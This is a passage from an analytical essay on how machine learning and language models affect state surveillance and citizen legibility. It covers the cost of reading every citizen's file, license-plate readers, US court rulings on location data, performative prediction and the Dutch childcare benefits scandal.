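The officials in Scott's history chose their categories first and then fitted people and land into them. Fourcade and Gordon argue that machine learning, in which software finds rules in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, removes the need to simplify society in this way, and that categories can now emerge from patterns in the data. They describe a pilot programme in which city health inspectors worked with Google to choose which restaurants to inspect, based on residents' searches about food poisoning symptoms. The older approach would start with the restaurants and require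 all of them to follow safety procedures.

More data does not necessarily give a state a fairer view. Fourcade and Gordon borrow the writer Evgeny Morozov's example of the Italian *redditometro*, which compares what people spend with the income they declare. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides cash sales, but not billionaires who keep their money in offshore trusts, because they never appear to spend more than they earn. Fourcade and Gordon also cite tools that supposedly predicted health needs or crime but were measuring health costs and police activity.

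Language models partly bring back the fixed category. An official can write a description such as "appears to be working while claiming sickness benefit" and have a model apply it to every file. A court can read the category because it is in plain words, but the model's judgement about whether a particular file fits it is harder to inspect.

### Are patterns harder to contest?

A person whom an office has put in the wrong category can often produce a payslip or birth certificate to show the mistake, but someone whose file merely resembles those of past offenders may have no single fact to correct. Fourcade and Gordon add that even experts often can't explain what a machine-learning system has done, so an official who says "the computer decided" may be telling the truth. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* argues that software now produces a simplified picture of the world and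 other software acts on it, so even the person in charge may not be able to understand the picture.

But scholars advising the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, made a reasonable case that an algorithm could leave a fuller public record than human officials do, because an agency has to build its legal principles and priorities into the system, and people could then challenge them. The same scholars warned that administrative law treats a rule as fixed, whereas a system that keeps learning may change after a court has reviewed it. Fourcade and Gordon welcome their proposals but object that reviewing decisions is not enough, because an agency may be able to justify a decision from the data it has without having to justify collecting the data.

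In Idaho, a new budget tool cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people, and it took a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs four years to find out why. The cause was gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet, which suggests that machine learning is not the main obstacle to understanding such decisions. A duty to disclose the spreadsheet would have let people check it line by line. Disclosing a learned pattern may not be enough, because someone also has to explain why it picked out a particular person.

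### Action

Databases already let offices act without an official making a new decision. Fourcade and Gordon list scores that summarise a person's history, red flags that start an investigation or stop a benefit, and thresholds that trigger a warning. Language models can also draft letters, ask for missing documents and read the replies. The same staff can therefore pursue many more cases, including any that were wrongly flagged.

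The same steps can help people whom a government would otherwise miss. In 2020 Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of household incomes. Its Novissi programme first relied on the voter roll, which recorded people's occupations and where they lived. To extend the programme to poor rural areas, Emily Aiken and colleagues used satellite images to help choose the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). They also surveyed about 9,000 phone users and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model then estimated other subscribers' poverty from their phone records, and the programme paid the poorest of them through their phones.

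Aiken and colleagues published their evaluation in *Nature* in 2022. The phone method reduced exclusion errors, in which a poor person who should qualify gets nothing, by 4 to 21 percent compared with the geographic methods the government had been considering. Togo had no full social registry, but they estimated that the phone method made 9 to 35 percent more exclusion errors than methods based on one would have made.

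Good conventional records would have served poor people better, but a registry takes years to build and the pandemic was already under way. The method also depended on people having phones. The project showed how a government with few records of its own could estimate the poverty of individual citizens from data that phone companies already held, even if nobody involved wanted control over the population.

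### The price of reading everyone

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. Suppose a government has 50,000 tokens of text, or roughly 37,000 words, about each of 250 million adults, for a total of 12.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Luna model in September 2026 at 10 cents per million tokens of input (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, reading all of it would cost $1.25 million. A clerk reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours per file, so the same job would take more than 300,000 clerks a year.

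The table also includes other costs. The summary length and the cost of human checking are invented, while the cost of web searches comes from experiments by Lermen and colleagues.

| Task | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every file | 12.5 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million | $1.25 million |
| Writing a summary of each | 1,000 tokens each at $0.50 per million | $0.125 million |
| Checking 1 percent by hand | Ten minutes each at $50 an hour | $21 million |
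| Searching the web about every adult | $1 to $4 each | $250 million to $1 billion |

Until late July 2026, reading the files with Luna's predecessor would have cost $12.5 million. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80 percent price cut for that model and cited large-scale document analysis as work that could become economical. GPT-6 Luna launched less than eight weeks later at half the reduced price.

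Prices usually fall more slowly than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. The rate is 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If these rates applied to reading files, the $1.25 million job would cost about $96,000 after a year at the 13-fold rate and $250,000 at the 5-fold rate. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to such work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, because they consist of tidy questions in subjects like science and mathematics.

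The estimate also assumes that the government already has the text. In practice it would need legal access to files held by many agencies and companies, and staff would have to scan paper, remove duplicates and put each document in the right person's file. Investigations, hearings and appeals would cost much more than the reading. But one department could spend $1.25 million from its ordinary software budget, so a legislature might never consider whether to read everyone's file.

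## Why do governments collect more about citizens over time, and can the growth be reversed?

When records are easy to read, governments have a reason to collect more of them, but this does not explain why they so seldom go back to collecting fewer. Elections, scandals and budget cuts might lower legibility as often as they raise it. Alston and Carugati argue that legibility mostly rises because of a ratchet, in which increases tend to last and reductions do not. If they are right, unrelated local choices can add up to greater legibility even when nobody coordinates them.

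### How the ratchet works

A police force can buy a new kind of camera within months, often from its existing budget. Legislators, judges and inspectors respond later because they first have to find out about the cameras, hear from the people affected and follow their own procedures. Alston and Carugati do not consider this delay a failure, because careful procedure helps make a correction legitimate. Meanwhile, officials use data from the cameras to make arrests and decide cases, and a later warrant requirement seldom reopens those cases.

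A new rule that stops an agency from collecting a type of record usually applies only to future collection. The agency can generally keep the records it already has, along with any copies and any models it built from them. By then its budget, staff and vendors depend on the data, so the agency and its vendors have reasons to keep resisting the rule.

Data also pass between agencies. A rule may bind the agency that collected a record but not another agency that can look it up, as in the Oregon dispute over immigration officers' access to police databases. Investigators sometimes deliberately hide this sharing. After getting a lead from secret surveillance, they assemble a second trail of evidence and show the court only that, so no judge considers whether the surveillance was lawful.

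State data collection can grow even if reformers are unbiased. A court or legislature can err towards legibility by restricting the state too little, or towards privacy by restricting it too much. Alston and Carugati claim that errors towards legibility last longer. Officials hindered every day by an overly strict rule press for its repeal or find another technology that collects similar data, while data collected under an overly lax rule remain after the rule is gone.

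### A worked example

Suppose that a country makes half an error in each direction a year, on average. Each year it undoes 80 percent of the standing privacy errors but only 20 percent of the standing legibility errors. If E is the number of errors standing, a the number that arrive each year and u the share undone, then:

E next year = (1 − u) × E + a

The number of errors settles when as many disappear as arrive, at E = a/u. That gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 privacy errors and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 legibility errors.

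| Year | Privacy errors standing | Legibility errors standing | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 2.23 | 1.61 |
| Long run | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.875 |

The reformers here are even-handed, yet the country ends up with four times as many legibility errors as privacy errors because legibility errors last longer. The imbalance persists but levels off, and more than half of it is there by the fifth year. It would keep growing only if errors arrived at an increasing rate or some of them were permanent. If one in ten legibility errors were never undone, the total would rise by one every 20 years without limit.

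Alston and Carugati define an error as a departure from the balance that a representative process would have chosen, and they say that no expert can identify that balance. Nobody can therefore count real errors, which makes their theory hard to refute. If a strict privacy rule lasts for decades, a defender of the ratchet can reply that it was never an error. It is easier to check whether legibility ever falls, and for how long.

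### Does acceleration outrun any correction?

Alston and Carugati think that democracies could cope with a steady ratchet, because institutions would catch up between one technology and the next. They argue that an accelerating ratchet "outruns any correction sooner or later". In the example, doubling the rate to one error in each direction a year doubles the long-run imbalance to 3.75. If the rate kept growing by 10 percent a year, the imbalance would eventually grow just as fast. So the claim is true as long as the speed of correction stays the same.

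The claim fails if correction also speeds up. With one error a year in each direction, the imbalance returns to 1.875 if the country undoes 32 percent of legibility errors annually instead of 20 percent. With four a year in each direction, it needs to undo 58 percent. However fast errors arrive, the required share never exceeds the 80 percent of privacy errors that the country already undoes.

A constant imbalance could still hide a great deal of harm. With four new errors a year in each direction, five privacy errors and almost seven legibility errors would remain uncorrected, and a person wrongly under surveillance gains nothing from an excessive privacy rule somewhere else. To hold uncorrected legibility errors at 2.5, the country would have to undo 80 percent of them a year if two new ones arrived annually, and all of them if 2.5 arrived. Above that rate, yearly correction would be too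 slow.

The paper also gives a short mathematical version, in which O(t) is the level of opacity at time t. A ratchet means that opacity is falling (dO/dt < 0), and acceleration means that it is falling ever faster (d²O/dt² < 0). Alston and Carugati say that the serious problem begins when the size of d²O/dt² exceeds the rate at which institutions can correct. But d²O/dt² is measured in opacity per year per year and a rate of correction in opacity per year, so the two can't be compared. It would be more useful to compare the opacity that new collection removes each year with the opacity that corrections restore. Opacity also cannot fall below zero, so the acceleration must eventually stop, though perhaps only when very little opacity is left.

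### Phone records and the US courts

The main evidence for slow correction comes from the United States. Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, and by 2006 the government was using Section 215 to collect telephone metadata in bulk, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. A court that sits in secret renewed the programme more than thirty times, under fourteen judges. The public learned of it in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015. Under the narrower system that replaced it, the National Security Agency still gathered more than 434 million call records in 2018 under just one of its two provisions.

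Alston and Carugati's account of the programme stops there, but later events fit their theory less well. In 2018 the agency began deleting all the call records it had gathered under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. By 2019 it had shut the system down, partly because the records were not worth the cost and trouble, and Congress let the underlying power lapse in March 2020. Agencies do sometimes give up data, at least when they no longer find it useful.

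The courts were slower still. In 1976 and 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or phone company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The doctrine remained almost unchanged until *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for phone location records covering seven days or more. The Court did not decide whether shorter periods or real-time tracking also require a warrant.

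The Court took up shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began with the 2019 theft of $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google received a handful of these requests in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

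On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the data covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was sufficiently justified and specific, so Chatrie may gain nothing.

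The ruling closed much of the gap that *Carpenter* had left, and it applies to other companies' location records as well as Google's. That made it more important than Alston and Carugati had expected. Writing before the decision, they thought the case came too late to matter, since Google had already changed how it stored location data and geofence requests hardly worked any more. But the ruling concerned data that police had demanded, and agencies can also buy data. Alston and Carugati cite 2022 research on US immigration enforcement, which could locate three in four adults through utility records and got much of its access to them from commercial brokers.

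| Practice | Start | Major correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk telephone metadata | 2006 | Act of Congress, 2015 | 9 years |
| Searching the phones of arrested people without a warrant | About 2004 | *Riley v. California*, 2014 | About 10 years |
| Geofence requests to Google | 2016 | *Chatrie*, 2026 | 10 years |
| Flock's plate readers | 2017 | Oregon's law on plate readers, 2026 | 9 years |

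Corrections took about a decade in each case, which is slow but does not suggest that corrections are getting slower. Four examples chosen to illustrate a theory can't establish much about the trend.

### Could AI speed up oversight?

Inspectors who oversee officials can search records by machine as easily as a tax office can. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, a police officer used plate readers more than 40 times to track a former partner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Software that compared every search with the case it supposedly belonged to might have flagged the officer after the first few searches. Flock, which makes the readers, announced in August 2026 that it would make misuse detection compulsory for all its customers. This may catch individual officers who misuse the readers, but Flock is unlikely to design software that tests whether its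 network should exist.

Reading time was not the main cause of the delays in the table. Bulk metadata collection lasted nine years, and the public did not know about it for the first seven. AI can't help outsiders read files that an agency keeps secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away people who could not prove that the government was watching them in particular. Trade secrets cause similar problems. Courts in Wisconsin let a judge consider a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, although the company that produced it kept the formula secret.

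Alston and Carugati fear that such secrecy reinforces itself, because each system that outsiders cannot examine weakens the next correction. AI would therefore help oversight most where the law already gives inspectors full access to the records and the power to stop what they find. Without those powers, AI's faster reading of records mainly benefits the agencies that hold the data.

### Everyday pressures to collect

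Flock's growth shows how government data collection can expand without a plan. Its cameras photograph passing cars and record their plates, make and colour. Alston and Carugati report that the company, founded in 2017, had placed roughly 90,000 cameras in about 6,000 municipalities, producing some 20 billion plate reads a month for a database that police could search nationwide. In August 2026 the company told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras. Thousands of local bodies bought them separately, without any electorate voting on a national tracking network.

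Much of the pressure comes from the public. People want the police to find stolen cars and missing relatives, and Flock says it helped with about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people, though "helped" might mean little more than an officer running a search. Still, a mayor who removes Flock's cameras can expect blame for the next unsolved crime. Austin ended its contract in June 2025. The following May, after a shooting spree across the city, its mayor said the technology could have helped police find the three suspects faster.

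Vendors have their own reasons to want more data. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how vendors have replaced outright sales with subscriptions. The vendor keeps the data on its own servers and can disable a camera if the city stops paying. Each new customer makes a shared network more useful to the others, so the largest vendor is better placed to win the next contract, which is selection in the sense used earlier. About 82 percent of US police agencies now have body cameras, by one count the paper cites, and these produce far more video than officers can watch. Vendors then offer AI to get some value from it. The ACLU campaigns against much of this technology, but the incentives it describes follow from how the companies make money.

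Grants and free trials hide the cost at first. In 2023 California awarded $267 million to local agencies to fight organised retail theft, and many spent part of the money on plate readers. When a grant runs out, the city must either pay for the readers itself or take away a tool officers are used to.

Savings targets also encourage governments to collect more about citizens, and officials cited savings when they began merging US federal data in 2025. In Britain, according to Biometric Update, the government estimated that its digital identity plan could save up to £45 billion by moving public services online. But the finance ministry had set aside no money for the plan, so departments would have had to pay for it from their existing budgets. Most of the savings were years away and the costs began at once, which gave the next prime minister an easy reason to cancel it.

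### What happened after governments turned back

If the ratchet were strict, reversals would be rare and brief. The following cases vary a good deal.

| Reversal | How long it has lasted | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany's halt to its census, 1983 | The count returned after four years, but limits on its use remain | A census that draws on registers, since 2011 |
| Britain's abolition of identity cards, 2010 | 16 years | Permits for foreign nationals, private identity checks |
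| Britain's cancellation of digital identity, 2026 | Under five months | A shared government login, checks on the right to work |
| Denver's break with Flock, 2026 | Under a year | Another company's plate readers, with stricter rules |
| Tempe's removal of plate readers, 2026 | Since late August | No planned replacement |

West Germany planned its census for April 1983. The census law let municipalities use people's answers to correct the population register, and let statistical offices pass some data to other authorities. Hundreds of local groups called for a boycott, more than a thousand people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, and the court suspended the census two weeks before it was due. In December the court ruled that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning they can in principle decide when others may learn and use their personal data.

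The court accepted most of the questions. It objected mainly to using the answers both for statistics and to update a register, because a government can't credibly promise statistical secrecy if it does both. It also reasoned that, because of computers, no detail was trivial any longer, since even a harmless one can become revealing when someone links it to others.

The government held a revised census in May 1987 and again faced a boycott. This time, officials had to separate names from answers, and municipalities could not use the answers to correct their registers. That prohibition has lasted almost forty years. The next census, in 2011, took most of its data from population and employment registers and surveyed only about a tenth of the population. Using registers was cheaper, and people could not boycott them by refusing to fill in a form.

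The court had considered this alternative in 1983 and denied that it was gentler, because linking all the government's files would require a single number for each person. Statisticians managed without such a number in 2011. In 2021, parliament passed a law making the tax number a common identifier in about fifty registers. Critics consider this the number the court warned against. The government argues that it is acceptable because of safeguards such as a website where people can see which offices have exchanged their data. The judgment restrained the state for decades, but it limited the use of census answers much more effectively than it limited the linking of registers.

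### Britain's identity cards

Britain issued identity cards during the Second World War and abolished them in 1952, after a judge criticised the police for routinely demanding them from motorists. The register behind the cards survived because the new National Health Service used it to keep track of patients.

In 2006 a British Labour government legislated for identity cards and a National Identity Register. The coalition that took office in 2010 repealed the law in December of that year. Officials destroyed the register in early 2011, so some accounts date the abolition to that year. This was an exception to Alston and Carugati's general rule that corrections do not reach data the state already holds. It was an easy case because only about 15,000 people had cards and hardly any office relied on the register.

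Keir Starmer's government tried again in September 2025 with a digital ID, stored on the phone, that workers would need to prove their right to work in the UK. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Starmer dropped the requirement in January 2026. His successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the whole scheme in July, according to The Star's *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). By then, PoliticsHome reported, the government had spent £15 million of an expected £1.8 billion.

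Privacy was only part of the reason Burnham stopped the new ID scheme. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, describe a plan that officials had developed in secret, without a budget, and then divided among three departments. Burnham had helped to introduce the earlier cards as a junior minister, and had warned in 2025 that the new scheme might take a great deal of time and come to nothing. Technical work had not begun, so he could stop it before anyone depended on it. Such schemes become hard to reverse only when people or institutions depend on them, and both British schemes ended before many did.

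Employers still have to confirm that new staff may work in the UK, and Dunlop and Rutter expect these checks to become digital. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) counts 275 private firms that provide identity services, including checks on the right to work and the right to rent. Burt (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that by September verification by certified private firms was close to becoming mandatory. People in Britain may therefore prove who they are on their phones almost as often as they would have under Starmer's plan.

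The state would still know less about citizens than if it had built a single register. The National Audit Office explains that using one login for several services does not connect the records those services hold. Each department still has to match the person to the right file, and the files are old and inconsistent. Some of the privacy that people in Britain have from the state therefore comes from poor record-keeping, which no law protects.

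### American cities and plate readers

Counts of the places that have turned against Flock's surveillance cameras differ. The ACLU found that more than 55 localities had ended contracts in the year to July 2026, according to Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and contracts that a city chose not to renew.

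Even the higher number is only about 4 percent of the roughly 6,000 municipalities where Flock had cameras. In MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company would gain seven customers in 2026 for each one it lost. That forecast now looks optimistic, since in December Focal News' *Flock Safety Cuts 28% of Workforce as Cities Cancel Surveillance Contracts* (2026) reported large job cuts after a year of cancellations.

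Leaks caused much of the backlash. Residents learned that federal immigration agencies had seen data their cities had not knowingly shared, and that deputies in Texas had used the network while investigating a woman they suspected of travelling for an abortion. Alston and Carugati treat leakage as a weakness in corrections, but here it also prompted a correction. The national network gave people in liberal cities a reason to object to cameras they might have tolerated if no one but the local police had used them.

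Some cities changed vendors but kept using cameras. Denver dropped Flock in February and later signed a one-year contract with Axon, a competitor that also sells to the Department of Homeland Security. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR that such cities were just "replacing one color of camera for another". That is a little harsh on Denver, which also adopted new rules on how long to keep the data and when to share them with federal authorities.

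Tempe, Arizona, went further. After a free trial of Axon's readers, it shut off all 33 of its Flock cameras in August and decided not to replace them (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). The mayor acknowledged that the cameras had helped the police but thought the potential for abuse was too great. Most of these reversals are less than a year old, and a serious crime or a change of council could undo any of them.

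Deletion dates may be more durable, because they take effect without a new decision. Under public pressure, Flock cut its default storage period in some places from 30 days to seven. At 20 billion reads a month, a 30-day limit keeps about 20 billion reads in storage at any time, and a seven-day limit keeps about 4.7 billion. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, with the computer deleting old reads every night. New Hampshire's far stricter rule requires police to delete a plate read within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for.

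### Privacy technology as a counterweight

Alston and Carugati point to tools that citizens can adopt without waiting for a court, as quickly as they can install software. The most widespread is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The company that carries the message cannot give police its contents, so investigators have to get hold of someone's phone. The government also cannot use the AI methods described earlier, such as summarising with a language model, on messages it cannot decrypt.

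Other tools protect less. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a person's browsing from their internet provider but exposes it to the VPN company. Shielded payment systems hide who paid whom on the public ledgers that most cryptocurrencies use.

Governments have tried to restrict some of these tools. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple weaken the security of a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when another company unlocked it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government secretly demanded access. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin, in August 2022. An appeals court ruled against the Treasury in 2024, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A few months later, however, a jury convicted one of the service's founders on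 a related charge.

A single company can sometimes limit what the state collects. Google's change to how it stored location data did more to stop geofence searches than any court had done by then, and it protected even people who had never thought about such searches. But Google made the change on its own and could reverse it, whereas the police must follow *Chatrie*.

Newer techniques let people prove one fact without revealing others. They can show they are over 18, for example, without giving their date of birth. A state could then check what it needs and learn nothing more. Alston and Carugati welcome this but worry that painless checks will become more common, because people will have less reason to ask whether a check is necessary. People also cannot encrypt what others record about them. A driver has to display a number plate, and an employer will report an employee's wages to the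 tax office however well she protects her phone.

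## What happens to people and rules when machines do the reading?

People who can't keep their details out of government records can still change their behaviour once they know how officials use those records. The government then updates its software with records of the changed behaviour, so citizens and institutions keep adjusting to each other. Ian Hacking noticed something similar about the categories people come to occupy, and machine learning researchers have since described the process mathematically.

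### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. Many public employment offices predict which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and send them on training courses. As *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) explains, if the training works, these people find jobs sooner, which makes the original prediction look wrong.

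Organisations usually cope by retraining the model on newer data. A model has reached a stable point if it stays the same when retrained on the data that its own use produces.

Suppose a benefits office predicts how many of every 100 claims will contain a mistake. When the prediction is high, staff demand more documents, and they count a missing document as a mistake. If the office predicts θ mistakes, it finds 10 + 0.5θ. The office first predicts 10 and retrains its model once a year.

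| Year | Predicted mistakes per 100 claims | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 |

At 20, the prediction is correct, so retraining changes nothing. Nobody chose that level, and half of the mistakes now come from the office's own demands for paperwork. An auditor who compared the predictions with the results would find the model perfectly accurate.

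Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. They also assume that the penalty for errors varies smoothly and rises steeply enough away from the best model. In the benefits office, each extra predicted mistake must produce less than one extra actual mistake. If it produced 1.2, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising until nearly every claim counted as wrong.

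Some systems have no stable point. For example, traders might cheat whenever the tax office expects them to be honest, because it then skips its inspections, and be honest whenever it expects them to cheat. Retraining the forecast on last year's results would then make it flip every year. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same pattern.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, whereas an optimal model has the lowest error of all models once people have reacted to each. An office can test for stability using its own data, but to find the optimal model it would have to know how people would have responded to models it never used. Neither test measures harm unless someone includes harm in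 the definition of error.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how an office could detect its own influence after retraining twice, if the effect is linear, as it is here. The prediction rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so the strength of the feedback is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the first prediction from the 15 mistakes found leaves the original 10. The stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

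Hardt also studies models with a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty made the office predict two-thirds of the mistakes it had last found, the office would settle at predicting 10 mistakes per 100 claims and finding 15. The model would be less accurate than before, but claimants would have five fewer mistakes.

These calculations become unreliable if a recession or a new law changes people's behaviour at the same time. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their experiments but assumed how borrowers would react. The theory therefore shows how an outcome nobody chose can arise and last, but not how often governments have produced one.

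### When people learn the rule

Nobody in the benefits example was trying to mislead the office. In "strategic classification", by contrast, people deliberately change what a system measures to get a better result, as French peasants did when they built houses with few windows.

There is good evidence that people do this when money is at stake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined who qualified for welfare. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

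Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app guessed facts about participants from how they used their phones, and paid them if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When the researchers revealed the rule, the performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average. The researchers also built models that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake, such as sending text messages, and the performance of these fell by only about 8 percent. An agency that keeps its formula secret to prevent cheating may therefore give up public scrutiny for a fairly small gain in accuracy, at least if it can measure how easy different behaviours are to fake.

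Large organisations may be better than individuals at tailoring the records that machines read. In the Medicare Advantage programme, the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so insurers pay contractors to search medical charts for additional ones. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this would cost the government $40 billion in 2025. In 2024 the responsible agency removed angina and a form of malnutrition from its payment formula and gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. An insurer now gets no extra payment under the formula for a patient who really has that form of malnutrition, because other insurers might report it too freely.

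Kaur and colleagues find that dropping the facts that are easiest to manipulate is generally not the best response. An agency may do better to keep such a fact if it predicts costs well and the alternatives are just as easy to manipulate. Stricter rules can also be unfair, because some people find it harder to adapt to them. A cleaner with three employers, for instance, has less room to rearrange her income than a business owner who can pay an accountant to do it. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) cites several studies in which rules designed to resist gaming placed heavier burdens on some groups.

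### Why rare cheating produces so many wrongful flags

Even if nobody games a system, most of the people flagged by accurate software can be innocent. Suppose 10 million people receive a benefit and 1,000 of them cheat. The software flags 99 percent of the cheats and 1 percent of everyone else. That is 990 cheats and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 100 is correct.

The result depends heavily on how common cheating is.

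| Cheats among 10 million people | Cheats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 990,000 | 90,000 | 92% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 99 percent detection rate in every row. To make half the flags correct in the first row, the vendor would have to cut false alarms from one innocent person in 100 to about one in 10,000.

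A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the software. If such a check also cleared 99 percent of innocent people, about 1,000 would remain under suspicion. An official who looks at the same faulty record will probably repeat the software's error. The harm also depends on what an agency does with a flag. A polite letter asking for a payslip does little harm, but stopping payments before checking the facts can do serious damage.

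### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a machine-learning model to give applications for childcare and rent benefits a monthly risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. Staff held up as many of the riskiest new applications and requests for increases as they had time to examine. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) told parliament that the aim was to correct mistakes before parents ran up large debts.

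According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2022), caseworkers examined about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019. They made every decision themselves, without seeing the score or knowing why the model had picked the case. But they applied the law very strictly, and could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim it because a document was missing or the parents had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

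Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office ordered parents to repay all the benefits they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. These practices dated back to 2004, nine years before the model, so the model can't have caused the scandal by itself. But it disproportionately selected single parents, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, and so directed the strict rule towards them. The ministry attributed some of this disparity to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but could not rule out bias.

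The office had included nationality in the model partly in response to a fraud involving Bulgarians at about the time it built the model. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully storing and using data on nationality. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicated how long they had been in the country, so deleting nationality alone would have left a good proxy for it in the model.

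The model's training resembled the worked example. Staff first trained it on claims they had already checked, then added claims the model had selected and some random ones. If a parent failed to send documents or the office lost them, staff could wrongly reduce the benefit, and the model could then have learned from that case as an example of an incorrect claim. But retraining reduced the weight on nationality as the model received more examples of correct claims by foreigners, and the office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018.

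Officials also reused the scores in fraud investigations and in an inquiry connected with terrorist financing. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that one group of these fraud investigations did not use the scores, and it had to correct that statement four months later.

The correction came mostly from outside the benefits office. Journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer representing parents exposed what had happened. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years, and the government resigned in January 2021. Compensation has been slow, and a committee warned that it could take 15 to 20 years, according to NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025).

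The compensation may also have gone to many of the wrong people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation whose sources said at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. The office had records of warning letters that could have identified many of these cases, and government auditors later found those records accurate. The junior ministers in charge of the compensation scheme had stopped its staff from using them, reportedly because politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

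Ministers wanted less fraud, the model's builders wanted fewer mistakes, and nobody in this history seems to have wanted more power over the population. Their local choices had severe effects when combined.

### Australia's Robodebt

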